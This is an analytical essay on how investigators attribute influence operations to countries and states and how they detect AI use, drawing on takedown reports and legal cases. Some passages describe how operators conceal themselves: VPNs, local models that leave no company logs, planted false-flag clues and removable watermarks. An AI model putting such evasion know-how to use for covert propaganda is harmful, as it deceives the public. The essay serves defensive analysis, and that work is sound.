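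"Bogus Bylines" used seven invented journalists, supposedly living in Western countries, to pitch articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. Some of the evidence for an Iranian origin comes from outside OpenAI's logs. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran, and X showed that his account there connected through a "West Asia" version of its Android app.

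The evidence for a state role is weaker. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial actor running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the actor. Agence France-Presse nevertheless described the report as an illustration of how "state actors" exploit AI tools.

The rating of Four for the articles also needs care. One persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, which is closer to a blog than to mainstream media because anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a better example of a breakout. It carried at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC count cited by NPR. One outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but OpenAI did not report how many people read the articles.

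OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The comparison is sound for "Dark Clark", which has a precedent in a 2020 Russian operation linked to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, the company behind much of the interference in the 2016 US election. The 2020 operation posed as an independent news outlet and recruited real freelance writers without telling them whom they worked for. Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI does not solve an operator's main problem, getting content in front of people in a credible way. Both October operations solved this problem as earlier operations had, by using someone else's credibility.

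Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, gives AI more credit in the Iranian case. He thinks it let the operators write English good enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago. The two views are compatible, since old methods can work better with fluent English. Together they mean that learning an operation used AI should barely change a reader's estimate of how far it spread.

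### When better evidence came later

Few attributions are properly tested, because operators seldom confess and governments keep their best evidence secret. But in a handful of well-known cases, prosecutors, leakers or reporters later produced evidence that the first investigators lacked. Most of these operations predate chatbots, so they test judgments about who was responsible, not about AI.

In September 2019 Graphika gave the name Spamouflage to a network of spam accounts that posted pro-Beijing videos, but did not establish who ran it. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass dissidents, and identified their unit as the 912 Special Project Working Group. Researchers linked accounts in the complaint to Spamouflage. In August 2023 Meta removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts and tied the network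 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

In four years, the attribution of Spamouflage went from identifying a political leaning to naming a police force. No court has tested the evidence at trial, since the officers charged in 2023 were thought to be in China. The name "Spamouflage" is also now used loosely. OpenAI saw some resemblance between "Nine—emdash Line" and Spamouflage but found no technical links, so the 2023 charges are little help in deciding who ran the newer operation.

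**Doppelganger** copied the websites of newspapers such as Der Spiegel and the Guardian. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, exposed it in September 2022. By December Meta had attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura and SDA. The US Treasury sanctioned both companies in March 2024. On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 domains and published an affidavit that quoted the operators' planning documents. According to the affidavit, the operators worked under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Putin's administration. Later that month a group of European news organisations reported on a large leak of SDA's internal files, which supported that account. Meta had correctly named the companies almost two years before evidence of who directed them became public.

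In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta attributed an influence campaign to the Israeli firm Stoic but did not say who had hired it. The New York Times reported the following month that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and spent about $2 million on it, which the ministry denied. The evidence of state involvement comes from the Times, and it rests more on the reporters' sources than on published documents.

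**Ghostwriter.** From 2017 someone broke into news sites and politicians' accounts in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland to plant stories hostile to NATO. The security company Mandiant, which named the campaign in July 2020, described it as aligned with Russian security interests. In September 2021 Germany attributed it to Russia's military intelligence service, and the EU associated it with the Russian state. That November, however, Mandiant reported high confidence that the hackers who supported the campaign were linked to the Belarusian government, partly because technical evidence placed them in Minsk. It had moderate confidence that Belarus was at least partly responsible for Ghostwriter itself, and could not rule out a Russian contribution.

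Germany may have had secret evidence, and Russia may have played a part. But the public case for Russia relied heavily on whose interests the stories served, and Belarus had many of the same interests. When the suspects are two allied governments, this type of content is weak evidence for one over the other.

**Romania.** Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 after a surge on TikTok. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 suddenly active TikTok accounts and suggested that a state was involved. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days later. Later that month the news site Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had found that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, paid for one of the TikTok influencer campaigns, which ended up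 helping Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors indicted Georgescu and alleged that Russia had run a hybrid campaign in the country.

The inauthentic activity was real, and Russian involvement is still plausible. But the documents that preceded the annulment did not prove who had organised the accounts, and at least one campaign that looked foreign had a domestic client. It is a mistake to treat everything that helped one candidate as a single operation.

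When investigators relied on account data or other technical traces, as with Doppelganger and Stoic, later evidence confirmed the country and linked the operations more closely to a state. Later evidence changed the attribution of Ghostwriter, which had depended on who stood to gain. However, five famous cases are not enough to establish an error rate, and the two kinds of evidence are rarely this easy to separate.

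### What the record leaves out

Setting a prior requires counting false claims as well as true ones, and the record contains almost no false ones. A company that investigates a network and finds ordinary citizens publishes nothing, and a company that gets an attribution wrong may never find out. The 30 operations that OpenAI exposed are the cases in which it believed its evidence, so they don't show how often such claims are true.

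The record also includes only operators who were caught. Linvill thinks the people behind "Dark Clark" got caught because they used AI as a shortcut for office work. A more careful team might run a downloadable open-weight model on its own computers, so that no AI company would have a log of its prompts. Exposure also changes behaviour. VIGINUM found that Russian operators' use of AI-generated images "has fallen drastically" since the reports by Meta and OpenAI, so the methods in last year's takedowns are an unreliable guide to this year's.

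Each company sees its own services, and the companies count different things:

- Meta said in December 2024 that it had removed 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China since 2017.
- Google counts "instances" of Spamouflage activity, which it calls Dragonbridge, and disrupted more than 65,000 of them in 2023.
- Microsoft counted more than 200 cases in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as in July 2024.
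- Anthropic reported in 2025 on a single operation for hire that ran more than 100 social media personas for several clients. It thought the work was consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed this.

Adding these figures together would be meaningless, and some operations would be counted twice. OpenAI found that the operation Anthropic exposed was run by the same actor as "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The number of takedowns also overstates the number of separate operators, because some operators come back. "Stop News" and STORM-2035 both returned after OpenAI had banned them, and the operators of "High Five" tried to return several times.

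Russia, Iran and China account for 81 of the networks Meta had removed by the end of 2024. Meta had already removed more than 200 networks by the end of 2022, so at least three in five of its takedowns involved other countries, often with operators who targeted their own compatriots. In the OpenAI table, Russia, Iran and China account for 16 of 19 cases. Part of the difference comes from Meta's broader definition, which includes purely domestic networks, and part probably comes from what each company looks for.

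An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that authoritarian states run 80 operations and democracies run 20, and that investigators expose 30% of the first group and 3% of the second. The public record would contain 24 authoritarian operations and, on average, fewer than one democratic one. A reader would see a ratio of at least 24 to 1 when the true ratio was 4 to 1. A lack of published cases about a Western state is therefore weak evidence that it runs no such operations.

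Western companies and researchers have exposed significant Western operations, but seldom. In August 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for covertly promoting pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces. Twitter listed the US and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and in November Meta linked the network to individuals associated with the US military. Meta had also taken down a network linked to people in the French military in December 2020, and its 2026 report includes operations from France and Spain. Among the cases reported by AI companies, Stoic is the clearest example.

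### Who publishes now

The American government lost much of its capacity to expose foreign operations within a year. Congress let the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, and the department closed the successor office in April 2025. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

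Before the 2024 election, US agencies publicly attributed specific fake videos to Russian actors, sometimes within about a day. In the autumn of 2026, classified assessments of Russia's midterm campaign reached the public through the New York Times and two Democratic members of Congress. Readers now get such conclusions without an official text for which anyone can be held accountable.

Researchers lost access to data in the same period. Twitter used to release full archives of the posts it removed, so anyone could check its attributions. It stopped after its sale in 2022, and the renamed X began charging for data access in 2023, at prices most academics could not pay. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track posts across Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had helped expose the US-linked network, lost most of its staff that year.

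Companies still report on influence operations, but less fully than before. Meta published threat reports every quarter until early 2025, but its 2026 report covers half a year. OpenAI has become the most regular publisher, with reports in February, June, August and October 2026. Some of these cover only one or two operations, and the August report lacks the list of named authors included in the June and October 2025 reports. In Europe, VIGINUM still publishes technical reports that other investigators can check.

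OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and every operation in them used AI, because OpenAI can detect an operation only through its own models. As AI companies publish a larger share of the record, influence operations will appear to rely more on AI even if operators have not changed their habits.

### Starting probabilities for each link

The record still supports rough priors if the source holds relevant data and has published a specific claim. The figures below are judgments, and another reader of the same cases could reasonably put most of them ten points higher or lower.

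| Link of the claim | Starting probability | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Inauthentic and coordinated | 95% | In the cases above, later evidence never showed a company's network to be a group of ordinary citizens |
| AI use, when an AI company reports its own users | 97% | The company holds the logs |
| Country of origin, from account data | 90% | Doppelganger, Stoic |
| Country of origin, mainly from whose interests the content serves | 65% | Ghostwriter |
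| Some tie to a state, for political content aimed at foreigners | 60% | Spamouflage, Doppelganger and Stoic point up; the frequency of firms with unknown clients points down |
| A particular agency in charge, without documents or witnesses | 15% | OpenAI named none in 19 cases |
| Spread to authentic communities on several platforms or further | 30% | 5 of 18 rated operations |
| Spread to news media or prominent people | 15–20% | 3 of 18 rated operations |

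The record of exposed operations can't be used to estimate how likely an operation is to have changed anyone's mind, because almost nobody has measured this. It is only slightly more useful for judging whether an operation belongs to a larger programme. When operators return after a ban, the work is continuing, but that doesn't establish a larger programme, because a marketing firm with a steady client would also return.

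The 60% estimate for a state tie should change with the operation's target and subject. "High Five" promoted a Philippine president to Filipinos and "Trolling Stone" defended one man in a criminal case, so a domestic or private client was the natural suspect in both. Content about a foreign war, aimed at a third country, has fewer private buyers, so a state tie is more likely. The estimate should not change just because the operation comes from a democracy. The American and French networks had military ties, and Stoic's client was reportedly a ministry, though investigators may have reported these cases because they could find the ties.

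These priors don't apply to claims from people without data. The posts that called AfD supporters Russian bots after the strikes on Yandex had no account data behind them, so a reader who started from the 95% in the top row would have been badly misled. The prior for viral accusations like these should be well below 50%, and the accuser has to supply the evidence to raise it.

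## Evidence about who runs an operation

In the cases above, account data pointed to the right country more reliably than reasoning about whose interests an operation served. Investigators treat these as different types of evidence, and most of them now use a scheme that Pamment and Smith (2022) set out in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*. The scheme crosses technical evidence (digital and financial traces), behavioural evidence (patterns of conduct) and contextual evidence (content, timing and political setting) with open, proprietary and classified sources:

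| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Posting times, cross-posting, who follows and shares whom | Stories, language, political setting, who benefits |
| Proprietary | Login data and other records inside a platform | The same patterns, plus private groups and attempts to get round security | The same, plus comparison with earlier takedowns |
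| Classified | Intercepts, and platform data that agencies get by warrant | The same, plus intercepts and informants | The same, plus secret assessments of a state's aims |

Pamment and Smith add a fourth column for legal and ethical questions, such as whether naming a culprit would expose an informant. The answers affect what an investigator publishes but are not evidence of who ran the operation. *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated the scheme for ADAC.io, an EU-funded research project, and in January 2026 Smith and colleagues tested the scheme on Russian cases. James Pamment co-wrote all three reports, so their agreement is not independent support for the scheme.

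The matrix shows which evidence an investigator has and lacks, but the evidence in any cell can be strong or weak. A clue's strength depends mostly on how common it is among innocent sites and accounts. Investigators rarely publish that rate, and often nobody has measured it, but a rough guess is usually enough to tell a useful clue from a useless one.

### A website with ordinary records

The domain fondfbr.ru belongs to a Russian organisation whose name translates as the Foundation for Combating Repression. It came to investigators' attention as the origin of an invented story that Ukrainian authorities had forcibly deported children to Spain. Smith and colleagues use it to demonstrate technical analysis, and they list four main findings from its public records:

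- The owner registered it through REG.RU, a large Russian registrar.
- The registration record gives the owner only as "Private Person".
- The site shares its IP address with about 1,700 others.
- It uses free security certificates from Let's Encrypt and renews them about every 90 days.

They interpret each of these as a possible sign of concealment or large-scale operations, while admitting that such features "can appear in many benign setups". That admission deserves more weight than they give it. Let's Encrypt supplies certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, and its certificates lasted 90 days, so the software renewed them that often by default. The .ru registry prints "Private Person" for any individual who registers a domain. Individual registration is a little odd for a foundation, but volunteers often buy domains for small organisations. The shared address suggests cheap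 hosting, and it is no stronger evidence of an influence operation for this site than for the 1,700 others that use it.

If each of the four features is 1.2 times as common among covert sites as among innocent Russian ones, which is a generous assumption, multiplying them gives a ratio of about 2. That would raise a prior of 1% to about 2%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the features are not independent. Someone who buys a cheap hosting package from a Russian company will often get the registrar, the shared address and the free certificate in a single purchase. Smith and colleagues' summary also lists the certificate in two rows, so a reader who counts rows would overestimate the evidence further.

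The case depends on the foundation's tie to Yevgeny Prigozhin, who established it and also founded the Internet Research Agency. Hardly any innocent websites belong to an organisation he founded. Being the first to publish a fabricated story is also good evidence, since many sincere people repeat false stories but few invent them. The technical records barely change the conclusion these two facts support.

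Prigozhin died in August 2023, so his tie to the foundation is better evidence of who created it than of who runs it now. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes the foundation, which it calls R-FBI, targeting Moldova's elections with methods consistent with Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads false stories through fabricated websites. That suggests the work continued after his death, but resemblance to a known operation is weaker evidence than a founder's name.

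### How researchers traced RT's copies

The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik from 2 March 2022. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, searched for websites that were helping RT get round the ban. They did the work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. Starting from a list of known sites, they looked for four types of connection:

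- **A link from RT itself.** RT's official social media accounts posted the new address. On 24 March, for example, its Spanish account told followers to try actualidad-rt.com if the usual page did not work.
- **Shared name servers.** A name server tells browsers where to find a site. Some domains used ns1.rttv.ru, which is RT's own. A stranger could not get a working site from that server unless RT's administrators set it up to answer for the new domain.
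- **The same site at the same IP address.** Two web addresses opened exactly the same website.
- **A shared tracking code.** Google Analytics, which measures visits to a website, gives each customer a code that directs the statistics to the right account. Unrelated sites have no reason to share one.

Balint and colleagues counted a site as connected only if they could confirm at least two of the four. Smith and colleagues describe this as a requirement for two technical matches, but a link from RT's own account is a public act by RT, not a technical match, and may be the best evidence.

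Requiring two matches guards against accidental ones. Someone who copies the source code of an RT page might copy the tracking code with it, and so appear to share an account with RT. The same person is much less likely to also use RT's name servers. But the strength of two matches depends on the strength of each clue. Most of the domains created after the ban used name servers of Megafon, a Russian telecoms company, and innocent sites use a big company's servers far more often than RT's.

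An IP address can be strong or weak evidence of who runs an operation. The address of fondfbr.ru is weak evidence because about 1,700 unrelated sites share it, but two RT addresses that open the same website probably have the same owner.

Using this method, the researchers found 19 alternative RT domains that people in the EU could still open. RT, or someone working for it, had created 12 of them after the ban. In a separate search for copies of RT's articles about Ukrainian refugees, they found five more sites with RT's content and design, but on servers that they could not tie to RT. They rightly left all five unattributed, because anyone can copy a website, though Russian involvement seems plausible. The same search found 112 sites that had copied whole RT articles. Researchers later used a tool announced in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *New Information Laundromat tool used to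 analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions* and found RT content on roughly 400 domains, including some ostensibly about spirituality. Some of those may have hidden ties to Russia, but the copied text is not enough to identify them.

RT's case was also easier than most. The broadcaster wanted its audience to find the new sites, and the German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* reports that Russian state media openly acknowledge using them. A covert operator tries not to leave such links. Operators may also learn to avoid shared servers. Before Germany's 2025 election, ISD's *The Achilles heel of EU's media sanctions* counted 20 mirror domains of RT's German service and 11 subdomains, spread over different servers.

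Balint and colleagues found no alternative domains for Sputnik, so their tracing worked only for RT. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia's successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026) later tied a Czech site called 42TČen to Sputnik's closed Czech edition. In March 2023 Sputnik Czechia had told its readers to follow a new Telegram channel, and 42TČen links to the same channel. Sputnik's post is strong evidence that the channel was its successor, because a stranger could not have published it. The link from 42TČen is weaker evidence, because any admirer could have added it. Whoever registered the site's first domain gave the name "Jiří Novák", the Czech equivalent of John Smith, and Czech administrators blocked the domain because the owner had supplied too little information. False names are much rarer among ordinary news sites than private registration, so this is a sign of concealment, but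 it doesn't show who the owner worked for.

### Patterns of conduct

Hackers often reuse tools they built themselves. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), a study of how investigators trace cyberattacks, gives the example of APT28, which consistently uses malware called Sofacy. APT28 is linked to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Influence operators mostly use the same platforms and methods as everyone else, so their conduct is less distinctive.

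Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that 10%, or about six, concerned actors located in China. All of these described coordinated efforts to discredit someone, and 67%, or about four, described the use of repurposed or hacked accounts. The sample is tiny and has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how far these traits distinguish Chinese actors from others. Political parties and angry customers also coordinate to discredit people. Hacked accounts are a better clue because ordinary campaigners don't use them, but the operator could still be a commercial spammer.

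Smith and colleagues analyse an invented story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other, which at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried. Three of them, Lenta.ru, Rambler and Kamchatskoe Vremya, published the same text and picture at the same time. The researchers take this as a sign of centralised publishing software, but newspapers all over the world publish identical agency copy within minutes, and Lenta.ru and Rambler belong to the same media group. The order of publication is more informative. Some outlets cited the state news agency RIA Novosti, which cited the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko, but another state agency, TASS, had published the story before he did. A genuine rumour would rarely reach a news agency before its supposed source had posted it, although Marochko might have phoned TASS before posting.

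The strongest behavioural clues point to both a shared origin and a false identity. For example, the corruption campaign that Smith and colleagues studied used templated comments, which unconnected readers would hardly ever post. Such a pattern establishes coordination, but an investigator needs evidence about the channel to establish who was coordinating.

### Language, working hours and VPNs

Language can reveal an operator's mother tongue, or at least the language in which the team works, but not who employs them. Russian is the everyday language of millions of people in Kazakhstan, Belarus, Ukraine, Israel and Germany, some of whom run marketing firms. Russian prompts can therefore be misleading, as in the case of the Facebook Pages that defended an alleged cult leader in Argentina. Errors in a foreign language are even less specific, because they suggest only that the author isn't a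 native speaker, which is also true of most immigrants.

Language errors in public posts are now a weaker clue to who runs an operation because chatbots correct them. Operators now type instructions to the chatbot in their own language, and the company that runs it keeps records. Evidence that any careful reader could once find in the posts is therefore now in private company records, which outsiders can't check.

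The hours when operators work can narrow down their time zone and suggest that the operation is their job. In 2014 the security company FireEye reported that the hacking group APT28 had built more than 89% of its malware between 8am and 6pm Moscow time, and more than 96% of it on weekdays. In 2018 US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking by the same group. The hours had indicated the right time zone, but an ordinary Moscow software company would have produced the same pattern. The timing of social media posts is weaker evidence than the timing of malware builds because free tools let anyone schedule posts.

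Most time zones also cover several countries. Moscow has the same time as Istanbul, Minsk, Baghdad and Nairobi, and, in summer, Kyiv and Helsinki. China has the same time as Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia. Iran is easier to identify because no other country is three and a half hours ahead of Greenwich. National holidays can be better evidence than posting hours. If a network stops posting for Iran's new year but continues through Christmas, most of its supposed American members are not American. That still doesn't show whether a ministry or a contractor in Tehran runs the network.

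A VPN makes a user appear to be somewhere else, so researchers who can see only an IP address may place an account in the wrong country. Pamment and Smith warn that such errors have produced inaccurate attributions. VPN use alone is almost worthless as evidence of wrongdoing, since people use VPNs for office work, privacy and foreign television. It is more informative when a user claims to be someone who wouldn't need a VPN for the service, such as a self-described American who reaches ChatGPT only through a chain of VPNs. Even then, it shows that the user is hiding their location but not where they are.

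### Who benefits

Pamment and Smith found that 83% of the 59 reports analysed the geopolitical context, 83% analysed narratives, and 95% did at least one of these. Only 15% checked who owned a website. Contextual analysis is the most common type of evidence in published reports, although it is the weakest for identifying an operator. However, 26 of the 59 reports did not depend on it, because they cited someone else's attribution. A reader who sees pages of narrative analysis may not notice that the attribution itself came from a platform's unpublished data.

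Narrative overlap is weak evidence that a state runs an account, because sincere people can repeat the same claims. Suppose 100,000 accounts are debating sanctions and 500 of them belong to a Russian operation. All 500 repeat the Kremlin's line that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia. So do 5% of the sincere accounts, or 4,975 people, some because they have lost their jobs. Operation accounts are 20 times as likely as sincere ones to repeat the line, which is a high likelihood ratio, but they are only 500 of the 5,475 accounts that repeat it, or about 9%. The share would be lower still if more sincere people held the view.

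Sincere people can also join something an operator started. In 2018, Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to inspire a demonstration, and hundreds of sincere people had signed up. An analyst who attributed accounts to the operator because they supported the demonstration would have accused all of these people.

Asking who benefits can suggest suspects, but most political events benefit several states, along with parties, companies and traders. The question is most useful for ruling suspects out. A state has little reason to pay for stories that damage it, so Russia probably isn't running a campaign that repeatedly harms its interests, unless the campaign is meant to hide Russia's involvement.

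Content occasionally contains stronger evidence of who is behind it. In 2023 a woman claiming to be a former Cartier intern appeared in a video about a $1.1 million purchase by Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. The Italian news site Open found that she was a student from St Petersburg with no connection to the shop. This is strong evidence that the video was fake and that someone recruited in Russia. It is better evidence of the video's source than the story's anti-Ukrainian message, which any opponent of Ukraine might have welcomed, but it doesn't identify who hired her.

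### Clues that someone planted

An operator can also imitate somebody else. The cost of doing so varies greatly from clue to clue, and the cheapest clues to plant are often also common among the innocent:

| Clue | How common among the innocent? | What it takes to plant |
|---|---|---|
| Another country's language, or its speakers' typical errors | Very common | A chatbot |
| Posts during another country's office hours | Very common | A scheduling tool |
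| An IP address in another country | Common | A VPN or a hacked computer there |
| Another group's tracking code | Rare | Copying a line of public source code |
| A working site on another group's name servers | Very rare | Its administrators' help, or a break-in |
| Long-running accounts from its earlier operations | Very rare | Control of those accounts |
| Payments from another state's agency | Very rare | Control of the agency's money, or convincing forgeries |

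The best-known planted clue comes from hacking. On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer took down the official website and Wi-Fi of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Parts of its code resembled tools of Chinese and North Korean hackers. The match that looked exceptionally good was in the Rich header, a hidden block of data that Windows programs often contain, which records the tools the programmer used to build them. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

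Such a match would almost never occur by chance, but the clue was easy to plant, because the attackers only had to copy a short block from a file that other people already had. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated programming tools from the 1990s, but the program contained features that those tools could not have produced, so the researchers concluded that someone had forged the header. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, and Britain said the GRU had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

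A rare clue is stronger evidence if it would be hard to fake and if it fits other evidence that a faker would have found difficult to control. It also matters whether the operator expected anyone to see the clue. The users who promoted the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. If they had been impersonating Russians, they would have wanted those signs in the posts, where people could find them. Pretending to hide the signs in private prompts would have made sense only if they expected OpenAI to read the prompts and publish a report.

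The possibility of a false flag deserves weight when the evidence consists mainly of clues near the top of the table, and much less when it includes payments or long-running accounts. It is not a reason to discount all the evidence. Accused states often suggest a false flag, which is easy to do.

### Microsoft's published rules

Few organisations publish their rules for attributing operations, but Microsoft did so in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023). The model adapts Pamment and Smith's matrix but drops the classified row and the legal column, leaving six cells. Under the model, analysts consider the evidence in these cells, then state their conclusion with words such as "probably" and give low, moderate or high confidence. Microsoft warns that even high confidence "still carries a risk of being wrong", that several countries often have similar priorities, and that some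 of them run false-flag campaigns.

Three days after that paper's date, Microsoft applied the model in *Iran responsible for Charlie Hebdo attacks* (2023). Hackers had stolen customer data from the French satirical magazine, which had invited cartoons mocking Iran's supreme leader. Microsoft had high confidence that a group it linked to the Iranian state was behind the campaign. The public signs included a hacktivist persona that claimed credit, a leak of private data, approaches to news organisations, and dozens of fake French accounts that made language mistakes native speakers would notice. The Record's *Microsoft accuses Iran's government of cyber operation against Charlie Hebdo* reports that Microsoft linked the attack to Iran because these features matched earlier attacks by the state.

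The magazine's leaked data was real, and the fake accounts are good evidence of an organised campaign. But a private hacker offended by the cartoons would also have claimed credit, leaked the data and contacted the press. Security Affairs' *Microsoft attributes Charlie Hebdo data leak to Iran-linked NEPTUNIUM APT* quotes Microsoft's statement that the FBI had identified the same patterns in October 2022, so an imitator could have read about them three months before the attack. Microsoft also said that it had "a larger set of intelligence", which may well justify its confidence, since it can see login data that outsiders cannot. The published signs alone are better evidence that the attackers sympathised with Iran than that Tehran ordered the attack.

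Under the model, Microsoft could have made the same claim without the extra intelligence. The model sets no minimum number of filled cells, and analysts don't have to estimate how often a clue also appears in innocent cases. They can also give one confidence level for the whole claim, from the fake accounts to the state's role. Analysts are supposed to use cautious verbs, but the headline has none.

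Smith and colleagues propose a stricter standard that requires independent indicators from at least two of the three types. This would help prevent what Palmertz, in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, calls "overattribution", meaning strong conclusions drawn from weak or ambiguous signals. But fondfbr.ru would meet the standard even without the link to Prigozhin, because its hosting records are technical evidence and its story about deported children, which suits the Kremlin, is contextual evidence. Smith and colleagues' corruption case also met the standard, yet its conclusion about the state's role went beyond its evidence.

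For each link in the claim, a better minimum would be at least one clue that is rare among innocent people and hard to plant. For RT's sites, the addresses that RT's own accounts posted are such a clue. The published case against Iran has no such clue for the link between the hackers and the state, so a reader who accepts that link is relying on Microsoft's access and track record, not on its matrix.

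## Evidence that AI was used, and for what

An investigator who has identified an operator still has to establish what that operator did with AI. Innocent people's work often shows signs of AI use too, so even a firm finding of AI use does little to show who is responsible. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, that he never filmed. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made it as an advertisement. Tuquero's *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (2026) reports that a conservative nonprofit also released AI-generated ads against him. In October 2026 researchers attributed another fake Talarico video to Russia, but they needed evidence beyond the use of AI to do so.

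The evidence that someone used AI runs roughly from strongest to weakest in this table:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's logs | Which tasks a user gave the model, and when | Cover one company's models; outsiders cannot inspect them |
| Prompt or refusal text left in a post | That a chatbot probably wrote the post | Anyone can type it as a joke or a forgery |
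| Watermarks and provenance data | That a file passed through a particular tool | Many tools add none; copying can remove them; lightly edited real photos may carry them |
| Automated detectors | That a file resembles known AI output | False alarms, new generators, poor copies |
| A viewer's impression | That the file deserves a closer look | Most people do little better than chance |

The order isn't strict. A watermark that its maker's own software confirms is better evidence than a stray line of chatbot text, for example.

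### What the company's logs can establish

In February 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers. It called the operation "Fish Food". The main user asked in Russian for batches of short comments in English. OpenAI searched for the comments and found exact matches on X and Telegram, posted by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In one batch, two of the Telegram posts quoted two others, so readers would have seen what looked like separate channels repeating each other's points.

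Matches like these are very unlikely to be coincidence. But a match alone doesn't show which text came first, since a user can also paste an existing post into ChatGPT to translate it. The logs show the order if they contain the text from before it appeared in public. They can't show what happened after the user copied it. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments reached the accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models did not write. Rybar's staff might run the accounts, or the accounts might belong to Rybar's customers.

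Logs are also the best evidence of what the operators wanted AI for. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including networks of amplifying accounts, and to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no on-the-ground activity matching the proposals. The logs are therefore strong evidence that someone at Rybar was drafting sales pitches, but only weak evidence that anyone bought the services.

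A reader should check whether a headline refers to ChatGPT's use in the campaign itself, such as writing comments that strangers read, or in office work that the audience never sees, such as tidying a budget.

### What the logs miss

An AI company can see only how its own models are used. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found hashtags from the report on several platforms, along with memes attacking Takaichi. On the art site Pixiv, one account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

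OpenAI learned about this campaign only because the user returned with reports about it. An operator who runs only open-weight models on a private computer leaves no logs with an AI company, and the user's reports mentioned local models too. Logs from American companies therefore overrepresent operators who are careless or think the better commercial models are worth the risk.

When a company reports that its models did not write something, the reader should lower the probability of AI use only a little, because the operator may have used another company's model. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that AI wrote a set of articles, and that an operator using AI would have chosen another company's model half the time. The company would then be certain to report a negative finding if AI wasn't used, and 50% likely to if it was. That finding lowers the odds of AI use from 4:1 to 2:1, which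 is a drop in probability from 80% to 67%.

### Leftover text and watermarks

Operators sometimes accidentally publish text that shows they used AI. In its May 2024 report, OpenAI noted that some had published its models' refusal messages on social media and on a website. Ordinary spammers make the same mistake, so such text is evidence of AI use but little evidence of who the operator works for.

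Leftover chatbot output is also easy to fake. In June 2024 a post on X that looked like a bot's error message went viral. It gave the bot's origin as Russia and included an instruction in Russian to argue for Trump, along with a notice that the account's ChatGPT credits had expired. Many people took it as proof of a Russian operation. But the code was malformed, the Russian was stilted, and OpenAI's software doesn't call any model "ChatGPT 4-o". Somebody had most likely typed the message by hand. A refusal message left deep in a dull article is more credible than one that identifies the culprit.

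Watermarks are harder to forge. Google, for example, embeds an invisible signal called SynthID in the pictures and videos that its generators make, and Google's software can check for it later. With provenance data, the tool instead attaches a signed record of how the file was made. Many companies use a shared standard for these records called C2PA, or Content Credentials.

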